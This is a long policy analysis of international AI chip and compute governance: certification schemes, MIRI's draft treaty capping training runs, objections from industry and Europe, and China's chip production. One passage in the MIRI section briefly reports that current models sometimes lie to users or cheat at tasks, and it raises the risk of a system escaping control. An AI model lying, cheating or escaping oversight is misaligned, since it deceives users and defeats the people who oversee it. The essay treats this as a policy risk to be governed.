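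The international network of AI safety and security institutes could help with the tests. It brings together government specialists from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. Belfield argues that if they agreed on how to run a particular test and each government adopted their procedure, that procedure would already be a standard. But the network cannot certify a state or stop a chip sale. The G7's reporting framework, which the OECD runs, gives companies a common questionnaire on how they manage AI risks. Companies take part voluntarily and describe their own practices. None of these bodies has set a common pass mark that an exporting government could use in licensing decisions.

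### A Gulf data centre, from application to loss of access

Suppose a Gulf state wants a data centre with 100,000 H200s, and that Trager and colleagues' certification system and Belfield's chip registry are both in force. At 40 percent of peak speed, the site could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 29 days, so it could host a frontier developer.

The state first passes a law that requires the three licences. It has few engineers who can judge a frontier model, so it asks the International AI Organization to monitor firms on its behalf, but the state remains responsible for fining offenders and revoking licences. Assessors then check that the law works in practice, for example that the regulator can obtain a data centre's records and shut out a tenant, even one the state owns. Once they are satisfied, the Organization certifies the state.

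Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for exports. A Gulf state could pay for a regulator, earn certification and still get no chips, because the United States could refuse the licence for fear of diversion to China. Suppliers could make the bargain fairer by promising a presumption of approval for certified states and giving reasons for any refusal.

In this case the United States approves the sale and ships 25,000 chips every six months. The registry records where each one goes. When a developer wants to rent the site for a large training run, the operator checks the developer's licence, and the developer sends the regulator its plan for the run, security measures and risk assessment. The Organization's staff review the tests before the regulator allows a release.

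After a year, with 75,000 chips installed, auditors compare the site's usage with the training runs that firms have declared. They find that one tenant used 30,000 chips for two months without declaring it. That is enough for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the licensing threshold. The state can settle the matter by fining the operator and cancelling the tenant's licence. If it protects the tenant instead, the Organization withdraws its certification, the United States withholds the last 25,000 chips, and certified countries stop buying AI services from the site.

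The 75,000 chips already there would keep working, so the penalty would take effect slowly as they aged. Belfield discusses chips that need a regularly renewed digital permit, which would let suppliers switch them off from abroad. Few governments would want to run their ministries on such chips, so smaller shipments are probably the more acceptable protection.

The Gulf state might also have an easier way to get its data centre. The AI Overwatch Act's licence exemption would let a "trusted" American company install the same chips there even if the host country had no AI law. An importer has little reason to accept safety standards if it can get similar access to chips without them.

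### Objections

O'Keefe admits that the content of the safety standards is still an open question, partly because researchers do not know how to control more advanced AI reliably. A regulator could require every recommended test and still approve a dangerous model. Belfield replies that testing will produce the evidence on which governments can agree. Governments can also adopt reporting and security rules before researchers solve the control problem. Release decisions are harder, because a country might lose its chips over a test that later turned out to be unreliable. An early agreement would therefore do better to punish secret training runs and poor security than disputed test results.

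Another objection is that the suppliers would judge themselves. Most leading AI developers are American, and the United States has more influence over chip exports than any other country. If the United States lost its certification, Taiwan would in theory have to stop sending it chips from TSMC, but this is very unlikely because Taiwan relies on American military support. The EU could more plausibly restrict American AI services, though this would hurt its own companies and invite retaliation. Peer review might expose a government that went easy on its own developers, but it could not make a powerful one change course. Chatham House says the United States prefers to shield its industry from any regulation, so it might fail the standards it was asking others to meet.

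Military AI is another gap, because Trager and colleagues cover only civilian systems. They expect military agreements to take longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied. A certified state could buy chips for a civilian data centre and then move its riskiest training run into a military programme. Exporters could forbid this in the licence but would struggle to check compliance.

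Importers may also see the arrangement as a cartel. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, quote France's AI commission, which complained that Biden's executive order would help reinforce "American dominance" by slowing AI development abroad. They expect similar reluctance from Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which want AI industries of their own. Baker replies that a small founding group should commit to a global regime and admit any state that accepts the rules. Belfield adds that export controls already shut some countries out, while his agreement would give them a way back in. This would help countries that cannot buy chips now, but those that already buy them freely would only take on new obligations.

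Chatham House finds that many developing countries care more about access to AI infrastructure than about writing their own rules. They might accept common standards in return for chips, or they might buy from a supplier with weaker requirements. Giving them votes could make the standards easier to accept. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some of the Organization's board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear ones, while still giving other states a voice. Importers could reasonably call that a cartel unless the other members had enough votes to deny a supplier certification.

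## The case for a treaty that limits AI training

A limits treaty would cap or forbid some AI training for every party, including the leading powers. A supplier club, by contrast, would leave American laboratories free to train AI systems of any size, and an access-for-standards agreement would let a certified country keep training as long as its developers passed the agreed tests. Supporters of a limits treaty think that restraining only a rival does not address the main danger, because the leading country could just as easily build a system that escapes control.

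*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before someone builds it. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Engineers can't adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal, and current models sometimes lie to users or cheat at tasks despite their developers' efforts. A much more capable system that behaved this way could permanently disempower humanity. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt.

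Competition makes it hard for anyone to stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found AI leaders increasingly agreeing that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk going first. Countries have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. Export controls could lengthen the American lead over China, but American companies would still be racing each other.

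Limiting training also avoids relying on safety tests that may not work. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting compute instead. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because once it does, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

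### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

The ban would cover models that companies already train routinely. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the proposed limit. People could keep using those models, but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training to any of them. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

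To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility and register it. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. A small company might move its servers to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

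The 16-chip limit is meant to make forbidden training impractically slow outside those facilities. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them running at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 6.4 × 10^15. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about five years. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 50 percent of peak speed and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast.

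| Training compute | What the draft does at this level | Time on 16 H100s, 16-bit numbers, 40% use | Time on 16 H100s, 8-bit numbers, 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Starts requiring approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Bans further training of existing models above this | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Bans all training runs above this | 5 years | 2 years |

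An undeclared cluster could enter the monitored range within weeks but would need years to reach the level that is banned outright. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a month at 40 percent utilization would take about 1,000 H100s, or roughly 60 hidden clusters working together. The draft treats clusters that work together as one, so linking them would also break the rules. A lower limit on the size of undeclared clusters would leave less room for evasion, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

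These times would shrink if researchers found ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22, which the same 16 chips could perform in nine to 23 days. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across separate sites, and better AI chips and chipmaking. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

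An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, the head could change a training threshold for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions or block a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, even on its own territory. The two countries would therefore have to rely partly on their own intelligence services to monitor each other.

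The council would also have some control over the supply chain. Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, but each sale of chipmaking tools would need both council members' consent. China could therefore block ASML from selling a lithography machine to an American factory, and the United States could block a sale to a Chinese one. The drafters treat tools more strictly because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since its political status would probably keep it from joining as a state. The drafters note that it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

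### Countries outside the agreement

Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the tools to make them to countries outside the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team responds in a post to the objection that those countries could carry on developing AI. It expects their existing chips to wear out or become obsolete. It also proposes banning imports of their AI services, so that their companies could not undercut firms that obey the rules. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved work, and poorer ones would get technical and financial help.

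Researchers could still move abroad and take their knowledge with them. Under the draft, people and companies from party states could not help with banned research anywhere, and the MIRI team wants researchers who break this rule to risk arrest even if they emigrate. The team also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for other countries to hire.

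If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a dangerous project, the draft would let any party with credible evidence take "Protective Actions". These could include sabotaging the project through cyber operations, seizing its chips or attacking its data centres. The acting state would have to use no more force than necessary, publish its reasons and stop once the threat ended. Other parties would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review whether the action complied with the agreement.

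### Two alternative designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine models above it at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to pause that model's development, but the treaty would not ban any training run in advance. Developers would also undergo security and governance audits, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. According to the paper, the treaty would ideally cover military models and could not be effective without the United States and China.

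A government confident in its developers would give up much less under this treaty than under MIRI's draft. But the decision to pause would depend on tests that Scholefield and colleagues consider immature, and each country would be responsible for stopping its own companies. The American and Chinese governments would be tempted to judge their own developers leniently. A fixed limit leaves less room for favouritism, though it also stops models that would have been harmless.

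The other design, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would set a global limit that the parties review at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues report the proposed threshold as 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's proposal bans training outright. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization would reach it in less than two days. Miotti and Wasil's plan is milder because it would allow an international consortium to develop more powerful models, above 10^24 FLOP. The conditional treaty makes no such exception, and Scher and colleagues mention a jointly monitored project only as a possible condition for eventually lifting their restrictions.

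In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil also propose starting with national law. They call on the United States and the United Kingdom to cap training at home immediately. The first country to do so would then draft the treaty. A willing government could act without waiting for China, but the cap would put its developers at a disadvantage while negotiations continued.

All three designs would need to adjust their thresholds as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting a threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors. This would use tests to measure progress, which is easier than using them to prove that a model is safe.

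### Support for slowing development in 2026

When Scher and colleagues published their draft, they said the political will for it did not exist. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in support of a more modest step, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, and the software developer Simon Willison lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

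The letter asks the US government to support international work on the technology and governance methods that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, it does not call for a stop or a pause. Reece (2026) quotes another passage, which says society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with risks and strengthen oversight. By signing the letter, Amodei therefore called for global cooperation to make a slowdown possible, but he did not endorse a training cap or a ban on research.

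OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, Axios reported. The US government had already shown that it could delay individual products. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. These measures restricted finished American models but did not limit training in other countries.

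Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path to their agreement, and its first stage is close to what the letter requests. In that stage, the United States and China would make a joint declaration, start tracking chips and fund research on verification, which is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement. They would then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. A government could support the early steps without accepting MIRI's view of superintelligence.

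But the letter's focus on automated AI development raises a problem for MIRI's draft agreement. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because, in August 2025, models did not seem capable of greatly speeding up AI research. They warn that once models can, governments will also have to monitor how people use them, which would require more intrusive inspections. If the signatories are right that automation is close, the agreement may need those inspections from the start.

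### Sovereignty

Under MIRI's draft, a French university that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete the run in two to five weeks. The two council members could also amend the agreement without other countries' votes. France could recommend a change, but the council would not have to adopt it.

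Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act quickly, and that it could admit other powerful states. They also note that governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. START I, a US–Soviet arms treaty, led to hundreds of on-site inspections, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Sensitive sites such as military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. But the START inspections were reciprocal, whereas France would have no equivalent power to approve training in the United States or China. Admitting more countries to the council would make the arrangement fairer, but each new member would also have a veto.

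Using force against countries that never joined is harder to defend. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which concerns armed attacks, and many governments would deny that a training run is one. Scher and colleagues point out that states already attack programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025, and argue that written rules would make abuse less likely. Those rules would restrain an attacker only if it cared about the council's verdict, and the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself.

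### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is "normally a bad idea". They see no alternative, because if governments limited only compute, better algorithms would keep raising capabilities. They worry more about sudden advances than steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. As precedents for controlling research, they mention US secrecy rules on nuclear weapons and the voluntary limits on risky genetic experiments that biologists agreed to in 1975.

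The drafters hope the ban would have "negligible collateral damage" outside AI. That seems optimistic, because it would cover improvements in making AI chips, and chipmakers use some of the same processes for smartphone processors. The ban would also be hard to enforce. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them, but they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop an alternative kind of AI unnoticed.

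Tracking researchers and centralizing chips could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, but a Chinese researcher could do little to make their government respect either.

### Leaving with a head start

A party could obey the agreement for years, keep its chips and then leave. The draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking tools or send them to places the council approves. The country could still face Protective Actions after it leaves. But a country that left in order to race would have little reason to cooperate.

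If a country expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the site could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours at 40 percent use. Other countries would know at once that something was wrong and could restart their own training, so the head start might be short. But the race would have resumed, and the side with fewer chips would have more to fear from the treaty's collapse. That side would probably be China, which might therefore demand limits on American chip stocks before it signed.

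Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if chips are kept, there is little time to stop a country that breaks the treaty. If governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues reject this option because it would also end the safe use of AI, and they trust monitoring and the threat of force to deter a breakout. They mention stronger safeguards, including mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Each government would have to let the other install these switches in its country's data centres.

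## The case against a supply-chain regime

A supplier club, an access-for-standards agreement and a limits treaty would all require governments to block some sales of chips or chipmaking tools. Toolmakers, chip designers, several European governments and some analysts think this would fail or do more harm than good. Most of them are criticizing American-led controls on China, so some of their objections would be weaker against an agreement that included China.

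### Lost sales and research budgets

Chip toolmakers fund research on new machines by selling current ones. If governments shut them out of China, they may have less to spend on that research just as Chinese rivals are trying to catch up. Hindustan Times (2026) makes this argument against the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to match US limits on tools for Chinese chipmakers. Applied Materials warns investors that export rules and trade disputes can make its products less competitive. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, says controls have also hurt the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Intel. It puts the industry's losses at hundreds of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown.

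The table shows how much ASML and Applied Materials, two of the largest toolmakers, have relied on China. The ASML figures come from Hindustan Times and Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. The Applied Materials figures come from the company's own accounts, edgar.tools, Bullfincher's *Applied Materials's Revenue by Region* and The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026). Applied's financial year ends in October.

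| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | China's share of Applied's sales | Applied's research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | 28% | $2.8 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | 37% | $3.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | 30% | $3.6 billion |
| 2026 | 19% (January to September) | 25% (final quarter) | $3.1 billion (first nine months) |

China's share of ASML's sales is based only on machines for 2022 to 2025, while the 2026 figure also includes servicing. Tokyo Electron relies on China at least as heavily. China's share of its sales fell by 8.4 points to 34.3 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. It rose to 38.6 percent in the second quarter, according to *Tokyo Electron Q1 FY2026 slides*. The company spent ¥278 billion, or 11.4 percent of its sales, on research in the year to March 2026, according to Envalith.

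ASML's 2025 accounts give a rough idea of what losing a fifth of sales would do to research. ASML's *Financial performance* reports sales of €32.7 billion and research spending of €4.7 billion, so a fifth of sales is about €6.5 billion. The effect depends on how the company responds, assuming that no other customer makes up the loss and that Chinese sales earn the average gross margin of 52.8 percent:

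- If ASML kept research at 14.4 percent of sales, the budget would fall by a fifth, or about €0.9 billion.
- If it took the whole loss of gross profit, about €3.5 billion, out of research, the budget would fall by 73 percent. The same calculation for Applied gives 77 percent.
- If it accepted lower profits, research would not have to fall at all. ASML made an operating profit of €11.3 billion after paying for research, and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders.

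If the loss of sales is lasting, a fifth is the most plausible of these figures, because ASML's research spending has stayed close to 15 percent of sales. That would be a serious cut to research, but shareholders could prevent it by accepting smaller payouts.

Advocates of controls can point to Applied Materials, whose research spending rose by 10 percent in the 2025 financial year even though its sales to China fell by $1.6 billion (Applied Materials, 2025). Its sales to Taiwan grew by $2.8 billion, which more than covered the loss. Tokyo Electron's finance head also expected sales of tools for advanced chips to offset the company's decline in China, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025).

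But these companies were selling during an AI boom, and a ban that began during a slump would hurt them more. Toolmakers also can't redirect every machine to other buyers. ASML says demand for its DUV machines outside China was slightly weaker than it expected in 2025, while Chinese demand was stronger.

Barring China from buying DUV machines would also hurt industries outside AI. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Without new DUV machines, Chinese factories could not expand that production, and supplies would tighten. This is a good argument against banning whole classes of older tools, but it hardly applies to controls on AI chips or EUV machines.

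### A push towards Chinese tools

A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an unproven local machine. If governments block the purchase, a Chinese toolmaker gains a customer, and the revenue and factory experience help it improve. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said that Chinese customers lack a strong motive to develop alternatives while they can buy its products, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까* (2026). Jensen Huang makes a similar argument about Nvidia's chips.

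The research firm Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A ban on servicing could help those suppliers further. A lithography veteran who uses the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that ASML's machines in China would then probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography machines. The company could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they work.

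Yet ASML's own executives weaken this argument, because their comments suggest that China faces the long delay that supporters of the controls want. Fouquet told investors in October 2026 that the chance of a major Chinese competitor was "still pretty low". Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) reports him saying that China would have "a very, very long way to go" even if it lost access to some ASML tools. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* reports that finance chief Roger Dassen called the MATCH Act counterproductive but accepted that limits on immersion machines "might slow down China".

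Supporters also doubt that continued sales would keep China dependent. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, says the Chinese government will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). There is some evidence for his view. China was trying to build a chip industry in the 1990s, and local toolmakers gained market share while Chinese factories were buying large numbers of ASML machines.

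Export controls probably speed up Chinese toolmaking, but they also deny Chinese factories better machines in the meantime. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how long Chinese toolmakers need to catch up. Joint controls strengthen both effects, because a factory with no foreign supplier left has to wait longer for good tools and has more reason to pay for local ones.

### Dependence on one changeable government

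James Lewis, who in 2022 set out how to build a new export control regime, is sceptical of the MATCH Act. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he says Europe's main security problem is Russia, which the United States seems to be accommodating. He thinks European governments will be hard to persuade to help with China after a year of American attacks on NATO, and that tariff threats will make it harder.

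Distrust matters because a country that joins a US-led regime gives up sales now in return for American promises about the future. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says Trump's reversals on the AI Diffusion Rule and Nvidia's H200 chip, while Congress was pushing for tighter controls, left partners with "the worst of both worlds" when they tried to plan. The H200 decision also fed a Dutch complaint, reported by IO+, that the United States wanted ASML to give up Chinese customers while letting Nvidia sell to China for a share of the proceeds.

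Importers also worry about depending on foreign suppliers. American or Chinese companies own most of the large data centres, so Chatham House warns other countries against relying on AI infrastructure they do not control. In December 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

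Advocates reply that staying out does not make a country independent. American rules already apply to Dutch machines that contain American technology, and a club would at least give the Dutch government a say. A trade expert in CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026) suggests that the EU could resist by invoking its Blocking Statute, which protects European companies from other countries' extraterritorial laws. But ASML would still need its American parts. Lewis concedes that Europe has a case for going along, because Chinese export policies could destroy European industries, but adds that Europeans do not need the United States in order to control their own technology exports.

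A common licensing policy could also make American decisions steadier, though a president could still withdraw from any agreement. The dependence argument is therefore strongest against clubs that treat American policy as the standard. It is weaker against a body like the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose, provided the United States does not dominate it.

### Chips and military power

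Lewis thinks chip controls do little to limit China's military power, which is a purpose the US government often gives for them. He argues that chips a decade behind the best are good enough for modern weapons, and that corruption has held back China's armed forces more than any shortage of chips. He notes that Russia invaded Ukraine and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz without advanced chips, and that China would not need them to invade Taiwan.

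The Cairo Review adds that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no links to the armed forces. It also warns that controls could make war more likely. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were using Taiwanese-made chips to approach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks), they might act against Taiwan when they otherwise would not.

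Supporters of controls worry mostly about what AI could add to military power. In a 2024 essay quoted in the Cairo Review, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that democracies should block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Lewis's examples do not refute this, because they concern wars that countries could start without advanced AI, not who would win a war in which one side had far better AI for cyberattacks, intelligence or planning. A company's civilian status is also limited reassurance, since an army can use a civilian model. Still, Amodei's argument depends on a forecast about AI, and Lewis is right that the controls impose costs before anyone knows whether the forecast will come true.

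This dispute matters less for agreements meant to prevent dangerous AI, since civilian systems could be dangerous too. For such agreements, the critics' better argument is diplomatic. The Cairo Review says American controls will block any global safety regime, because none can work without China. That prediction now looks too strong, since Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in 2026, while many of the controls were in force, to keep humans involved in major military operations. However, such a promise is much easier to make than a verified limit on training.

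### What the critics would do instead

The smallest change would be to control less equipment. The MATCH Act originally covered every immersion DUV machine, but a House committee narrowed it in April 2026 after industry objections. Under the narrower version, according to The Vanguard USA, agencies would identify "key chokepoint" equipment, such as the light sources in DUV machines. A short list would leave more of the toolmakers' ordinary business unrestricted. It might not help ASML much, since its machines depend on those light sources, and Dassen was still opposing the bill in October.

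The Cairo Review essay also proposes easing controls on some chips used for inference (running a trained model) to build trust in talks between the United States and China. Supporters of controls object that reasoning systems and AI agents need a great deal of inference, so those chips matter too. The essay also proposes reviving the Bletchley process (the series of AI safety meetings that the United Kingdom began in 2023) alongside these talks, with full Chinese participation.

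Chatham House would keep export controls but add other layers. Governments would set compute thresholds for training powerful models, make cloud companies verify their customers, and restrict who can query advanced models, for what purpose and at what scale. If a barred developer could not buy chips and tried to rent them in Malaysia, the cloud company would have to check the developer's identity. If the developer then tried to use an American model instead, the query limits would apply. Getting past all three layers would be harder than smuggling chips.

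Chatham House acknowledges that these layers work only if allies run them jointly, because developers would exploit gaps between national rules. Its alternative therefore needs even more cooperation than a chip agreement. Rules on queries would also do nothing about models whose weights anyone can download. The Cairo Review calls for the whole industry to publish its weights, so a government could not fully follow both its advice and Chatham House's.

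European leaders are trying to reduce their dependence by investing at home. On 3 December 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a coalition of Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Mistral, a French AI developer, will work with ASML on European computing capacity. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan large centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots. Hürriyet Daily News reports that, according to the French presidency, the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035.

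Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, while ASML, Europe's largest technology company, spent €4.7 billion on research alone in 2025. The European Commission is also preparing a fund that could invest in AI and chips. More European data centres would protect customers if a foreign cloud company cut off service, but the operators would still have to buy AI chips from abroad. Design centres would not quickly end that reliance, because Europe lacks the factories to make the most advanced chips. IO+ notes that ASML sells almost nothing in Europe.

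## Does control of chips still limit frontier AI?

A supplier club, an access agreement and a limits treaty all become ineffective if somebody can build frontier AI without the goods they control. China might make enough chips itself. Better training methods might let developers build a dangerous system on ordinary hardware. Or a developer might avoid expensive training by downloading a finished model or copying its answers. The evidence from 2026 suggests that China will stay short of chips for years, but it is much less reassuring about more efficient training and copied models.

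### Chinese AI chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line, and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes the newest ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also slower. Its output would equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed) and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. At the upper end of Epoch's error range, it would still produce only 6 percent as much.

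Other analysts get similar or lower figures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even two million Huawei chips would provide only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and four million only 2 percent in 2027. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of all this year's Ascend chips use a slower kind, adequate for processing a user's prompt but less suited to generating the answer.

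CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. In one forecast, it devotes 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 if it relies on Chinese memory, because Nvidia's chips will have improved too. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with Epoch's estimate of nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028.

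DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind and that manufacturing capacity was the one real problem, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. He expects that shortage to ease in about five years. Epoch's estimate of how far the chips lag is longer, at three to four years. Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. Having the design sooner helps, but it doesn't provide more memory.

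These comparisons with Nvidia matter for staying ahead, but the absolute number of chips matters more if the aim is to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. In practice it would probably take longer, because many of the chips have slow memory and Huawei's software is immature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei's own engineers could not get a training run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

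China also has access to far more compute than one year of Huawei's output. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). That is about 14 percent of the 20 million that Epoch counted worldwide. A developer that gathered even a small part of this compute could attempt a very large training run.

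### Lithography and other tools

SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers of a chip in several passes through an immersion DUV machine. This method, called multi-patterning, is slow and causes more defects. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80. At that yield, SMIC needs about twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

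Defects affect large chips most, because each is more likely to contain one. Epoch gives the example of a process in which 70 percent of chips are good when each is 137 square millimetres, the size of a phone processor. At 800 square millimetres, about the largest a single piece of an AI chip can be, only 12 percent would be good. Huawei probably made the processor pieces in its newest Ascend chip smaller for this reason.

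New export controls will not remove the DUV machines already in Chinese factories. By one estimate there are at least 340, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. World Journal, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese chipmakers aim for more than 500,000 by 2030. They would almost certainly need many more DUV machines to reach that target, so controls on those machines matter more this decade than the distant prospect of a Chinese EUV machine.

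China has begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move towards limited commercial use in July. If the machines prove fast and accurate enough for a factory, a supplier club would lose much of its power over SMIC. A prototype can't show this, because a factory needs machines that print thousands of wafers with very few errors.

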